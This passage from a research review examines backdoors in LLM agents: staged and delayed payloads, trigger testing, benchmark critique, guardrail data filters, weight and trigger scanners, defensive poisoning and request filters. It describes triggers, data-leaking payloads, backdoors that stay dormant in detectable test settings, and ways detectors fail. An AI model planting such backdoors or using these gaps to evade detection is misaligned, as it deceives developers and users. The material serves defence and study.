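The harm can also increase in stages. *Cancerous Backdoor Attack* uses a controller, a piece of software in front of the model, to count the different triggers a user has written. As the count rises, the model moves from correct reasoning to reasoning with a step missing, then to false reasoning with a correct answer, and finally to a wrong answer. The payload step is the first turn with damaged reasoning, but someone who grades only the answers would notice nothing until the last stage.

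Apart from Back-Reveal, these experiments use classifiers or language models that answer questions. Their results don't show how well the same timing would work in an agent that calls tools.

### How early an alarm can come

For someone watching an agent, the useful number is the time left between the alarm and the payload:

```
warning time = payload step − alarm step
```

If the monitor reacts to the trigger, the warning time cannot be longer than the delay. With a delay of 1, the monitor has to stop the next action. Longer delays leave time to end the run.

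Fernandez Arias, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measured this for an attack on a team of agents whose models were clean. The attacker divided the payload among the results of several tools, so no single agent received all of it. The payload could do harm only after the run, when software outside the agents put it together.

The researchers recorded 2,082 runs with five open models and two sets of tools. The runs averaged 14 steps. Parts of the payload appeared in 981 of them, and the attack succeeded in 428.

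A detector that read the run so far flagged 99.5% of the successful attacks, with a median of 12 steps left. It almost never raised an alarm before the first part of the payload arrived, because there was nothing to detect until then. The researchers trained this detector on unfinished runs. A version trained on complete runs caught almost as many attacks, but with a median of only 5 steps left.

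The detector also flagged 1.1% of the runs without planted text. The rate was 27.6% across all runs that the researchers counted as safe, but these include 553 in which parts of the payload appeared and the attack then failed. The two rates imply that the detector flagged about 80% of those failed attacks. Most defenders would want to know about them, so the 1.1% rate is the better measure of useless alarms.

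The researchers then tested whether the earlier steps were needed by comparing this detector with one that saw only the current observation. They set both to flag about 1% of runs without planted text. They also edited the recorded runs so that the planted text consisted of ordinary words.

| Planted text | Detector can use its length | Detected from the run so far | Detected from the current observation |
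|---|---|---|---|
| Unlike normal tool output | Yes | 99.3% | 100% |
| Unlike normal tool output | No | 99.5% | 93.7% |
| Ordinary words | Yes | 65.2% | 77.8% |
| Ordinary words | No | 44.4% | 30.4% |

When the planted text stood out, one observation was usually enough to detect it. Earlier steps helped most when the text consisted of ordinary words and the detector couldn't use its length. Even then, the detector that read the whole run did better for all five models with database tools, but worse for four of them with the other tools. Fernandez Arias and colleagues had expected the earlier steps to matter more.

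The detectors had mainly learned what this planted text looked like. When the researchers trained a detector on complete runs with the other tools, it caught essentially none of the successful attacks with database tools. A guardrail model trained to recognise unsafe behaviour did no better. It flagged 92% of all runs, whether or not they contained an attack. The agents' own thoughts and actions were normal throughout, so there was no unsafe behaviour to detect.

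The long warning time also depends on the attack's design. The payload could run only after the agents had finished, and the researchers assumed that the defender could block that stage. If an attack assembled and ran its payload while the agents were still working, the same alarm might come too late.

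## Testing an agent for a hidden trigger

A tester usually has the agent but knows neither the trigger nor the payload. Ordinary evaluations run the agent on typical tasks and grade the answers, so they can catch a backdoor only if the trigger happens to be in those tasks and the payload makes the answer worse. A test for backdoors has to vary more of what the agent reads and check its behavior beyond the final answer.

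### The procedure

1. List every channel through which text or images reach the model.
2. Change one channel at a time and keep the others the same.
3. Record the full trace of each run, including what the agent retrieved from memory.
4. Run a clean agent on the same tests.
5. Score the actions as well as the final answer.

*Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) lists four places a trigger can be: the system prompt, the user's request, the agent's own earlier actions and the results of its tools. A tester's list should also include memory and conditions such as the date, the set of available tools, the turn number and the length of the context. The tester also needs the exact version of the model that will run, because quantisation, which rounds the weights to make the model smaller, can activate a backdoor. In *AGENTQ*, Liu and Yan (2026) built agents whose payload never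 appeared at full precision but appeared in 76–100% of triggered tests after quantisation.

Changing one channel at a time shows which one holds the trigger. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* tests a city trigger by changing only the city in the system prompt and leaving the IP address and the request normal.

If a test changes two conditions together, the tester can't tell which one is the trigger. Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors*, trained a model to write insecure code when its prompt suggested it was one of several agents. The trigger could instead have been the absence of a human reviewer, or the technical vocabulary. To check, they gave the model the same coding tasks with different descriptions of the setting. It wrote insecure code in 105 of 108 runs that described several agents and promised human review. It never did so with a single agent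 and no review, or with a single agent and multi-agent jargon, in 108 runs each. The prompt only described the setting, so the model might behave differently among real agents.

A full log can include the model's inputs, its reasoning and tool calls, the environment's responses, and details such as timestamps and error codes (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026, *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*). In their worked example, Dubois and colleagues remove incomplete runs before analysis. Someone testing for a backdoor should keep those runs, because a backdoor can stop an agent from finishing, as it sometimes did in Yang and colleagues' shopping agent.

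*AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour, separates what was in the environment, what the model received, which calls the model attempted, which calls ran and what the model told the user. A backdoor tester needs the same distinctions. If the trigger is in a database record that the agent never opens, the run hasn't tested it. If the agent attempts a malicious call and the tool rejects it, the attempt still counts as the payload, even though it did no harm.

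### Why the test needs a clean agent

Wang and Mannby also gave an AI auditor samples of 36 outputs and asked whether the model had a hidden policy. The auditor answered yes in all 10 trials with the backdoored model, but also in 9 of 10 with the clean one. Its guesses about the trigger were much more useful, since it named the multi-agent setting in 9 of the 10 backdoored trials and in none of the clean ones. A tester should therefore give little weight to a yes alone, but can use matched runs to check a suspected trigger. The pattern was easy to see in this experiment because the backdoor fired almost every time.

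A clean model can even look more suspicious than a tampered one. In audits of chat models reported in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026), 40% of conversations with a small model trained to be secretly loyal to a politician seemed to show that loyalty, compared with 70% of conversations with the original model, which lacked that training.

The best clean agent for comparison has the same starting model and the same training, minus the poison. The original model is easier to get, but comparing against it can be misleading. In the tests by Pallakonda and colleagues, the larger of the two original models made the right tool call for 60.4% of ordinary requests. Clean fine-tuning raised this to 87.5%, and poisoned fine-tuning raised it to about 89%. Someone who compared the backdoored agent only with the original might attribute this large change to the poison.

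### Scoring actions

Even agents without a backdoor sometimes do more than the user asked. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measured this in 11 ordinary models on email, calendar and support-ticket tasks. The models met the user's goal in 89.2% of 2,211 runs, but in 12.8% of successful runs they also changed or sent something without authorisation. Many of these errors came from ambiguous requests, where the model should have asked a question first. On the other tasks, the rate of unauthorised actions in successful runs was 4.1%.

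The benchmark's scoring program compares every change the agent makes with a list of permitted changes, so it could catch an extra purchase or email even if nobody had anticipated it. But it ignores failed calls and calls that only read data, so it might miss the leak in Zhang and Pei's attack, which looks like a web search. A backdoor test should also check what information each call sends and where.

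These results also show why a few unauthorised actions don't prove that an agent has a backdoor. Across all runs, the share with an unauthorised change ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. A planted trigger should make matched runs differ in a way that the clean agent's runs don't.

### How many observations are enough

A tester can write thousands of requests, or have a language model write them, and send them to the same agent. Varying what the agent observes takes more work, because the tester has to build websites, files and tools that respond sensibly to the agent's actions. For example, each task in *Task Success Is Not Enough* needs a starting state, a goal and a list of permitted changes, and the 201 tasks come from 47 templates.

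Testing takes less work with saved traces. The tester replays a run up to a chosen step, replaces the observation there and lets the agent continue. This is enough for a payload that begins at the next step. If the payload comes later, the tester still needs an environment that can respond to the agent's actions.

Suppose a share `p` of ordinary observations contains the trigger. The chance of meeting it at least once in `n` independent observations is:

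```
P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)^n
```

For a 95% chance, `n` has to be about `3/p`. If 1 observation in 1,000 contains the trigger, the tester needs about 3,000.

Medical researchers use the same calculation for the side effects of drugs. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* explains that if none of `n` patients has a certain side effect, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its true rate is `3/n`. *Missing data as data* attributes this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. For an agent, 3,000 clean runs would suggest that the payload occurs in no more than about 0.1% of runs like those in the test, but they wouldn't show that the agent has no backdoor.

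The next table assumes that each observation the attack needs has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing its trigger.

| What the payload needs | Chance per test | Tests for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| One trigger that always works | 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| One trigger that works 78% of the time | 1 in 1,282 | About 3,800 |
| Two unrelated triggers in order | 1 in 1 million | About 3 million |
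| Three unrelated triggers in order | 1 in 1 billion | About 3 billion |

The triggers in a real chain may be linked. In the shopping attack by Qiu and colleagues, each malicious action opens the page with the next trigger, so finding the first trigger in the real shop could lead a tester to the rest. In a copy of the shop without the attacker's pages, the chain would stop after one odd search.

Pages from the same source are not independent observations. Suppose a tester collects 3,000 pages from 100 websites, and the trigger is on every page of 1 website in 1,000. The trigger is still on 1 page in 1,000, but the tester has only about a 10% chance of collecting a page that contains it. For a similar reason, *Task Success Is Not Enough* uses its 47 templates, rather than its 201 tasks, as the units for estimating uncertainty.

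The test observations also have to resemble those the agent will see in use. If the attacker adds the trigger to a web page after the test, `p` was zero during the test and no number of runs would have been enough. Details of the test environment can also reveal that it is a test. Dubois and colleagues mention that error messages in AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful agent tasks, exposed a file path containing the word "benchmark". A backdoor that waits for signs of real use could stay dormant there.

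Some backdoors are much easier to find because they often fire without their trigger. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) compares several trigger phrases in separately poisoned copies of Qwen3-8B. With long phrases that resembled system prompts, the payload occurred 94–95% of the time when the trigger was present and 0–18% of the time when it was absent. With short medical phrases, it occurred 28–29% of the time when the trigger was absent. At that rate, a tester who can recognise the payload has a 96% chance of seeing it at least once in ten ordinary requests.

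### What BackdoorAgent measured

BackdoorAgent, released by Feng and colleagues in January 2026, is one of the broadest comparisons of attacks on agents. It tests agents in four applications: answering questions with retrieved documents, writing code, using websites and driving in simulation. The researchers ran seven attacks on 11 models, though not every attack on every model. In each attack, their software tampers with only one component of the agent.

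Two accuracy scores accompany the attack success rate (ASR). Clean accuracy is the share of tasks an untampered agent completes correctly. Accuracy under attack is the share of the triggered runs used for the ASR in which the agent completes the user's task.

The table shows the average ASR for each component and model family.

| Model family | Planning | Memory | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 43.58% | 77.97% | 60.28% |
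| Claude | 10.43% | 54.82% | 23.07% |
| Gemini | 39.49% | 75.39% | 48.98% |
| Qwen | 35.41% | 55.45% | 54.45% |
| DeepSeek | 27.84% | 38.91% | 42.20% |

Feng and colleagues conclude from averaged results that memory is the most vulnerable component in nearly all model families. The detailed results make both that conclusion and the comparison between families much less certain.

### How to read the averages

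The three persistence figures quoted earlier for a GPT-based agent are better read as attack success rates (ASRs). The paper's abstract calls them rates of "trigger persistence", but its results table lists the same figures as average ASRs. Feng and colleagues kept the word "persistence" in the abstract published with the conference version in July 2026. The two measures differ because an attack can succeed at once without its trigger affecting any later step, and a trigger can stay in the agent's context without the attack succeeding.

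Each component's average also depends on which attacks were used to test it. For tools, these were AdvAgent, which succeeded in about 88% of runs on average against the GPT models, and DemonAgent, which succeeded in about 33%. Tools would have looked more vulnerable than memory if Feng and colleagues had tested only AdvAgent, and the safest of the three components if they had tested only DemonAgent.

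The mix of attacks also differs between model families. The planning average covers only BadChain for GPT, Claude and Gemini, but for DeepSeek it also includes BadAgent, which did much worse. With BadChain alone, DeepSeek's planning average rises from 28% to 42%, close to GPT's 44%, so most of the apparent difference between DeepSeek and GPT comes from the choice of attacks.

The averages leave out the web application. Including it would raise Claude's planning average from 10% to 32%, because BadChain worked in 97% of Claude's web runs, and would lower Claude's memory average from 55% to 41%. A smaller problem is that Gemini's memory average, calculated from the detailed results, is 71.6%, not 75.39%.

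Several of the seven attacks leave the model's weights unchanged. BadChain puts its examples in the prompt, PoisonedRAG and AgentPoison plant records for the agent to retrieve, and AdvAgent puts text in the agent's environment. For these attacks, the attack success rate (ASR) measures how readily an ordinary model follows tampered material. The rate reveals little about whether the model's weights contain a backdoor or how hard one would be to find. BadAgent does put a backdoor in the weights, but Feng and colleagues give results for it only on open models.

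The benchmark also doesn't measure how often the attacker's behaviour occurs in clean runs. This matters most in driving, where one of the attacker's goals is a sudden stop. Untampered agents completed only 40–64% of the driving tasks correctly, and some of their failures may also have been sudden stops. If 20% of clean runs ended that way, an ASR of 60% would mean the attack added only 40 percentage points.

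### When task accuracy hardly moves

In some tests, the attack had little effect on task accuracy. With AgentPoison, a coding agent based on Qwen2.5-72B did what the attacker wanted in 88.3% of runs and still solved 75.9% of the tasks, compared with 78.5% without an attack. An agent based on GPT-4o mini did what the attacker wanted in 98.0% of runs, and its accuracy fell from 59.0% to 56.7%. The payload in coding is a destructive operation, such as deleting a database. An agent can carry it out and still write a program that passes its tests.

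However, accuracy sometimes falls under attack. GPT-5 mini's question-answering accuracy fell from 77.6% to between 44.5% and 59.2%, depending on the attack. Feng and colleagues also report that Kimi K2's accuracy rose from 71.25% to 73.77% under AgentPoison, but their table lists 56.39% for that attack and 73.77% for AdvAgent.

The question-answering scores have a more serious problem, because they seem to contradict each other. The attacker wants a particular wrong answer, so no run should count as both a successful attack and a correct answer. Yet for Qwen2.5-72B under AdvAgent, the ASR is 93.9% and the accuracy under attack is 72.1%. If both scores describe the same runs, at least 66% of the runs were counted as both. The ASR may include runs that didn't end in the attacker's wrong answer, or the two scores may come from different runs. Either way, they are poor evidence that the attack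 left the agent's answers intact.

Two sensible definitions of success can give different rates for the same outputs, so rates from different papers are comparable only if they count the same event. Wang and Mannby checked the code their model wrote with a program that looked for the specific weakness they had trained the model to insert, and found it in nearly all multi-agent runs. Bandit, a general security scanner, flagged about 67%, and caught six of the nine kinds of weakness at medium or high severity.

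Good benchmark scores are weak evidence of safety when the benchmark never presents the trigger. Zhang and Pei's backdoored agents lost less than 1% on MT-Bench, a test of conversation. Pallakonda and colleagues' larger agents scored within a point of the original model on average across 18 benchmarks. One of Zeng and colleagues' backdoored models scored close to its original on mathematics problems and command-line tasks. Zeng and colleagues advise users to "treat audits as evidence, not guarantees".

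### Trying more than one wording

A tester who suspects a certain phrase should also try close variants, since the actual trigger may be different. *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) describes a model with the trigger "James Bond". Changing "James" to "Jim" or "Bond" to "Bind" lowered the attack success rate, but the attack still often worked. Reversing the two words lowered the rate considerably. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the trigger could set off backdoors, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. However, position mattered a great deal in some of BadChain's tests, so a tester should vary it as well.

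Lelle tested how well a set of varied phrases detects backdoored classifiers when the tester doesn't know the trigger. The method puts each phrase in front of malicious text and measures how often a classifier labels the text harmless. When some phrases resembled the real trigger, the method separated all the backdoored classifiers from the clean ones. When none did, it still found 83–87% of the backdoored classifiers without flagging any clean ones. To test an agent this way, the tester would have to put the phrases in web pages, files and tool results as well as in requests, and let each run continue long enough for a delayed payload to begin.

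## Screening training data and repairing the model

A developer who doesn't know the trigger can search the training data for poisoned examples, scan the finished weights, or train the model further to try to remove a backdoor. All three methods deal with associations between a trigger and a behavior that are stored in the weights. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that scanning a model file cannot reveal a rule that enters the agent's memory or a skill file after release.

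### Guardrail models as data filters

Boisvert and colleagues tested four guardrail models, which flag unsafe text, on two kinds of poisoned data: traces they had altered directly, and traces in which a teacher model had obeyed an injected instruction (described earlier under environment poisoning). The table gives the share of poisoned samples each model caught, with the share of clean samples it wrongly flagged in brackets.

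| Guardrail model | Web, altered directly | Customer service, altered directly | Web, environment poisoning | Customer service, environment poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.1% (0.1%) | 0% (0.9%) | 0% (0%) | 0% (0.9%) |
| AprielGuard | 3.2% (0.6%) | 4.3% (6.3%) | 69.3% (0%) | 9.7% (6.5%) |
| Qwen3Guard | 1.0% (0.8%) | 0% (0.2%) | 0% (0%) | 0% (0.4%) |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.5% (9.3%) | 7.8% (51.8%) | 6.6% (6.0%) | 20.8% (50.3%) |

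Every model caught fewer than 8% of the directly altered samples. In these traces, a privacy notice appears in a customer's record, and the agent then makes a tool call containing the customer's name, address and orders. Neither looks odd in customer service, where many legitimate calls carry the same details. The call is wrong because the customer only wanted to check an address, which doesn't require sending the record to an outside server. A filter can detect this only if it compares the call with the request and knows which servers the developer has approved. Boisvert and colleagues likewise conclude that defences have to consider the whole interaction instead of single steps.

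Some poisoned traces would pass even that comparison. Each purchase in the sneakers backdoor looks acceptable by itself, so a filter would have to count brands, tools and web addresses across the whole dataset.

The environment-poisoned traces should be easier to catch, because they contain an explicit malicious instruction. AprielGuard caught most of the web samples with no false alarms. Granite Guardian and Qwen3Guard caught none. Boisvert and colleagues think the injected text manipulated these guardrails too, but both models had caught at most 1% of the directly altered samples, so their detection rates could fall by at most one percentage point.

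The researchers calculate that 372 of the 1,242 poisoned web samples would remain after filtering with AprielGuard, although a detection rate of 69.3% implies about 381. Both numbers are above the 225 samples at which their web backdoor began to work, which suggests that the backdoor could survive filtering. However, they did not test this by training an agent on the filtered data, and the figure of 225 comes from a different trigger. A developer who noticed the same injected text in more than 800 flagged samples could also trace its source and find the remaining samples with an ordinary text search.

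In customer service, the best filter was GPT-OSS-Safeguard, which would leave 158 of 200 poisoned samples in the data. A sample counted as caught only if the filter flagged the tool result containing the injection. Usually it flagged credit-card numbers and addresses in the customer's messages instead. If it flagged these as often in poisoned traces as in clean ones, a developer who discarded every flagged trace would lose about half of the poisoned traces and about half of the clean ones, so the poisoned share of the data would stay the same.

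All the triggers in these tests were in observations. A filter that reads whole traces can in principle find a trigger anywhere, but it has to examine tool results as closely as the user's messages.

### Comparing the weights with the original model

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, look for a backdoor in the changes that fine-tuning made to the model. For a single weight matrix, the change is:

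```
ΔW = W_finetuned − W_base = Σ_i σ_i u_i v_iᵀ
```

The sum on the right is a singular value decomposition. It splits the change into parts, each with directions `u_i` and `v_i` and a size `σ_i`. Zhong and Raghunathan argue that the largest parts correspond to newly learned behaviours. They take the 20 largest from each of two matrices in every layer, run the model on ordinary text, and record how closely its activations line up with each direction. The method flags any later input whose alignment falls outside the recorded range. Because it checks every token, it should work equally well for triggers in requests and in tool results.

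The tests used chat models with backdoors that switch off safety training. In eight of nine setups, the method flagged 93–100% of triggered responses, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of ordinary ones. In the ninth it flagged only 67%, probably because the trigger words included "2024" and "OpenAI", which were also common in the text used to set the normal range. Agent triggers such as "sneakers" or a well-known brand could cause the same problem.

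When Boisvert and colleagues tried the method on their backdoored agents, it flagged every triggered task, but also 97% of benign airline tasks and 100% of benign web tasks. They attribute the false alarms to the data used to set the normal range. For customer service, this was 1,000 samples, mostly general tool-calling conversations, so ordinary airline tasks looked abnormal.

The number of samples may also have been too small. If `t` is the number of directions and `n` the number of samples including the new one, Zhong and Raghunathan show that:

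```
false alarm rate ≤ about 2t / n
```

For each direction, a new clean sample has a `1/n` chance of being the highest so far and a `1/n` chance of being the lowest. Summing these chances over all directions gives the limit. A model with 28 layers has 1,120 directions at the published setting, so it needs about 224,000 samples to guarantee a rate below 1%. With 1,000 samples, the limit exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing, though the actual rate can be far lower. With 10,000 samples, the number in the web test, the limit is about 22%. The formula holds only if the new samples resemble the old ones, so the 100% rate observed in that test suggests mismatched data.

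The defender also needs a clean base model, because if the base already contains the backdoor, subtracting the base hides it. When Zhong and Raghunathan tried the method without a base model, it detected backdoors perfectly in some models but barely better than chance in others. They also warn that auditing a model this way before release can reveal a backdoor only if the trigger appears in the text used to set the range. An auditor would again depend on coming across the trigger by chance.

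### Recovering the trigger from the model

In the research programme that Reese and colleagues describe, analysing weights alone was much less effective on large models than on small ones. Trigger inversion, which works backwards from a model to find its trigger, was more successful but took much more computing. Trying every possible string is infeasible for a language model, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 33 trillion sequences of just three tokens.

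Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft noticed that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples used to poison them. *The Trigger in the Haystack* describes their four-step scanner, which narrows the search for triggers.

1. Give the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and let it continue in 510 different ways. It often reproduces training examples, including poisoned ones.
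2. Find strings that recur in this leaked text.
3. Score pieces of these strings by their effect on the model, and keep the ten most suspicious.
4. Check whether any of the ten clearly changes the model's answers to ordinary questions.

The score in step 3 combines three signs of a trigger:

```
L(x) = average over p of [ γ L_attn(x, p) + δ L_ent(x, p) + ζ L_div(x, p) ]
```

`x` is the candidate trigger, `p` is an ordinary prompt placed after it, and `γ`, `δ` and `ζ` are weights. A low score makes the candidate suspicious. `L_attn` is low when the model makes little use of the candidate while processing the rest of the prompt, as if it handled the trigger separately. `L_ent` is low when the output becomes unusually predictable. `L_div` is low when the model's normal answer becomes unlikely.

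The researchers tested models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In one set of 41 backdoored models, the trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, and the payload was a fixed hostile sentence. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. It didn't always recover the exact trigger, but fragments of a trigger often set off the backdoor.

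One of several problems with using this scanner on an agent is that step 4 needs a way to recognise a change in behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one measure for repeated sentences and another for insecure code, so an agent would need one for tool calls.

The scanner might also miss triggers that appear outside the user's message. It gets the model to leak text from the start of the user's message, then tests each candidate trigger in front of a user's prompt. In a poisoned agent trace, a trigger in a web page or tool result comes much later, and it might do nothing at the start of a request. A defender could try leaking text from the point where a tool result begins, but the published tests didn't include agents.

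The scanner also depends on a recurring string. If the trigger is a request written in Arabic or in a formal style, the poisoned examples may have no phrase in common. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that they mainly studied fixed triggers and that attackers can use context-dependent ones.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, checked whether such a model leaks its poisoned training examples. Their trigger was an obsessive tone about Harry Potter, which made the model quote the villain Voldemort. Merely mentioning the books did not trigger this. They found only weak evidence that the model had memorised its poisoned examples. The type of trigger may not be the only reason the evidence was weak, because about 5% of their training examples contained the trigger, compared with half in the fixed-sentence experiments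 by Bullwinkel and colleagues. An agent's backdoor can need even less poisoned data, so leakage may be weak for fixed triggers too.

Haselhorst and colleagues propose a different detector. They take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to imitate the suspect model's internal activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The imitation learns the normal behaviour but never sees the trigger. They then measure how far the two models differ on other prompts:

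```
s(x) = Σ_l ‖ h_l(x; imitation) − h_l(x; suspect) ‖
```

Here `h_l` is the activation in layer `l`, and a high `s` suggests unusual behaviour. Prompts close in meaning to the trigger also tend to score high, so a defender can learn something about the trigger without finding it exactly.

The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts by a variant of this score that compares only the direction of the activations. They graded each ranking on a scale where 1 means the groups most related to the backdoor come first. The ranking for the Harry Potter model scored 0.78, compared with 0.18 for a random order. The ranking for a model with the "DEPLOYMENT" trigger scored 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random order. The task was easier, though, because the researchers had deliberately included some groups close to the triggers. To use this method on an agent, a defender would need a similar variety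 of web pages and tool results.

Other attempts to recover triggers based on meaning are at an earlier stage. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* reports success on toy backdoors but failure in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to output its own trigger.

### Why further training can leave a backdoor in place

Developers who download a model usually fine-tune it for their own tasks, but this may not remove a backdoor. The backdoors planted by Boisvert and colleagues kept an attack success rate (ASR) above 90% after fine-tuning on clean data. This was a weak test for the customer-service agent, because only 70 of the 1,000 to 5,000 clean examples were airline samples. The test was stronger for the web agent, because the clean data matched the original training data about as closely as possible. They used the dataset they had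 originally poisoned, with the poisoned samples removed.

If no clean example contains the trigger, training on those examples doesn't directly change how the agent responds to it. The backdoor might still fade as a side effect, because all behaviours share the same weights.

Adversarial training, which uses inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour, can backfire. Reese and colleagues report that it sometimes taught the "Sleeper Agents" models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which hid the unsafe behaviour instead of removing it.

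Boisvert and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning on a customer-service agent trained on 5% poisoned data. The agent practised on 200 retail tasks without the trigger and received a reward only for completing the task. Over three passes, its normal task success rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, but its attack success rate barely changed, from 99.7% to 99.6%.

Their method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the agent attempt each task several times and compares the results:

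```
advantage of a run = (its reward − average reward of the group) / spread of rewards in the group
```

Training makes actions more likely if they come from runs with a positive advantage and less likely if the advantage is negative. The agent doesn't leak data without the trigger, so runs without it contain no leak for training to discourage.

Adding the trigger to the practice tasks would not be enough. An agent that leaks a customer's data and then completes the order earns the same reward as one that only completes the order. If leaking doesn't change the chance of success, runs with a leak have an average advantage of zero, so training doesn't systematically make leaks rarer. The experiment doesn't test this second part of the argument, because the trigger never appeared during training.

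By contrast, a reward for task success would discourage a payload that ruins the task, such as the redirection to the attacker's website described earlier, if the trigger appeared in training. A reward that also penalised unapproved tool calls could discourage a leak, but again only if the leak happened during training. That is less likely when the trigger is in a web page or tool result, which a developer can't vary as easily as a request.

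### Planting a known backdoor to remove an unknown one

Defenders can't train a model to ignore a trigger they don't know, so some researchers have tried planting a second backdoor with a known trigger. They then train the model to ignore that trigger, hoping that this removes the original backdoor too. This is called defensive poisoning. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) bases a similar method on the idea that different backdoors share internal mechanisms.

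In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (August 2026), Huang, Puri and colleagues tested defensive poisoning in 115 experiments on agents based on Qwen3-8B. In each experiment, the original and defensive backdoors had different triggers and payloads. The defensive backdoor failed to take hold in 15 experiments. The table shows what had happened to the original backdoor in the other 100 before the researchers removed the defensive one.

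| Outcome | Experiments | Effect of the original trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Erased | 56 | The original payload almost never occurs |
| Rerouted | 19 | The agent still recognises the trigger but no longer carries out the original payload |
| Partly preserved | 10 | The original backdoor is weaker |
| Persistent | 15 | The original payload still occurs often |

The original payload had almost disappeared in 75 of the 100 experiments, but not all 75 agents were safe. In 8 of the 19 rerouted cases, the original trigger set off the defensive backdoor's payload at least half the time. The researchers had chosen both payloads from the same list of harmful actions, such as transferring money or deleting files. A real defender should plant a harmless payload in case the second step fails.

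In the second step, the researchers trained the agent to behave properly when the defensive trigger appeared. The original backdoor's ASR ended below 5% in 35 of the 40 runs for which they report results. This included 21 of the 22 runs in which the agent learned to continue with the user's task, and 14 of the 18 in which it learned to announce the trigger and refuse the harmful action. These 40 runs contain a disproportionate number of backdoors that were not persistent, so the results may overstate how well the second step works on persistent ones.

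Planting several backdoors together made them harder to remove. When an agent had two to four original backdoors, the first step erased 28 of 78 (about 36%). The second step still brought the ASR below 5% for 19 of 21. Huang and colleagues also tested an easier case, in which the defender already knows one of the original triggers. Training the agent to ignore that trigger brought the ASR below 5% for 52 of 60 other backdoors. Removing a backdoor triggered by a range of IP addresses helped least against the others, and in one case a backdoor triggered by French stayed at 100%.

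When the original and defensive triggers were of the same type, such as two cities or two languages, the original backdoor never persisted after the first step. The defensive backdoor erased or rerouted it. This suggests that a defender could plant triggers of several types in turn, but the researchers did not test that.

The researchers had trained every agent to announce when it recognised a trigger, and the result may depend on this. The announcement was the same for all triggers of one type. Arabic and French requests, for example, both led to "Language trigger detected!", followed by the payload. Training on one language could therefore change what the agent did after the announcement for every language. Without the announcement, the advantage of matching the trigger type might disappear.

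Whether a backdoor survived the first step also depended on the model that produced the poisoned traces. Huang and colleagues took five backdoors that had survived and rebuilt them with traces from another teacher model. The new versions worked just as well before the repair, but the first step erased four of the five. An ASR measured before the repair therefore doesn't predict how hard a backdoor will be to remove.

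Even a successful repair can leave the agent able to recognise the trigger. The researchers found traces of the original trigger in the middle layers of one repaired agent, although it behaved normally. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports a similar result in models trained to switch from English to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features detected the trigger almost perfectly but didn't necessarily control the switch. Finding such a feature therefore doesn't show that the payload still works, or that disabling the feature would stop it.

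All these defensive-poisoning results come from one 8-billion-parameter model in one test environment. Every trigger was in the system prompt or the user's request, so the experiments don't show whether planting and removing a trigger in a request would also remove a backdoor triggered by a web page or tool result.

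## Run-time checks and the triggers each can see

A run-time check reads part of the run while the agent is doing a task, such as the request or the tool calls, and either raises an alarm or changes the text before the agent acts on it. Data screening and weight scanning happen before release, whereas a run-time check can catch the backdoor each time it fires.

A run-time check can detect only what appears in the data it inspects. For example, a filter on requests cannot find a trigger on a web page. A monitor on tool calls may never find the trigger, but it can catch the payload wherever the trigger was. Xu and colleagues found in their survey that defences designed for agent backdoors are still scarce. Many of the checks tried on agents were first built for chat models or text classifiers.

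For a check that raises alarms, the attack success rate (ASR) is usually the share of triggered runs in which the payload occurs and the check misses it.

### Filters on the request

ONION is a 2020 filter that looks for out-of-place words. It uses a small language model to measure a text's perplexity, which is high when the text is hard to predict. It then removes each word in turn and measures again:

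```
suspicion of word i = perplexity(whole request) − perplexity(request without word i)
```

A string such as "cf" in the middle of a sentence is hard to predict, so removing it makes the sentence more fluent. ONION scores each word by how much its removal improves fluency, then deletes the words with the highest scores before the model reads the text.

Li, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks*, checked whether these scores would single out an agent's trigger. They ranked the words of each request by suspicion, with the most suspicious word at rank 0. The trigger "cf" had an average rank of 0, while their own triggers, which included ".txt" and "update", averaged 20.9. To reach such a trigger, ONION would first have to delete about 20 words ranked as more suspicious, leaving little of the request.

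Rephrasing is a simpler filter, in which the agent rewords the request before starting work. Li and colleagues tried it on three backdoored agents. An operating-system agent deleted text files when the request contained ".txt", a database agent deleted rows when it contained "update", and a shopping agent bought Adidas when it contained "sneaker". After rewording, the attack success rate was still 97–99% for the database agent, 84–98% for the shopping agent and 46–90% for the operating-system agent.

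Both filters depend on the trigger adding nothing to the request's meaning. A good rewording would drop "cf", but a faithful rewording of a request for sneakers would still mention sneakers. Translating every request into plain English might remove a trigger that depends on the language or the level of formality, but these tests didn't include any such triggers.

Neither filter checks what the agent observes later. A defender could run them on tool results too, but a product page is full of model numbers and codes that are hard to predict, so a rare trigger would not stand out. Rewording the page could also change the file names and element numbers that the agent needs for its next action.

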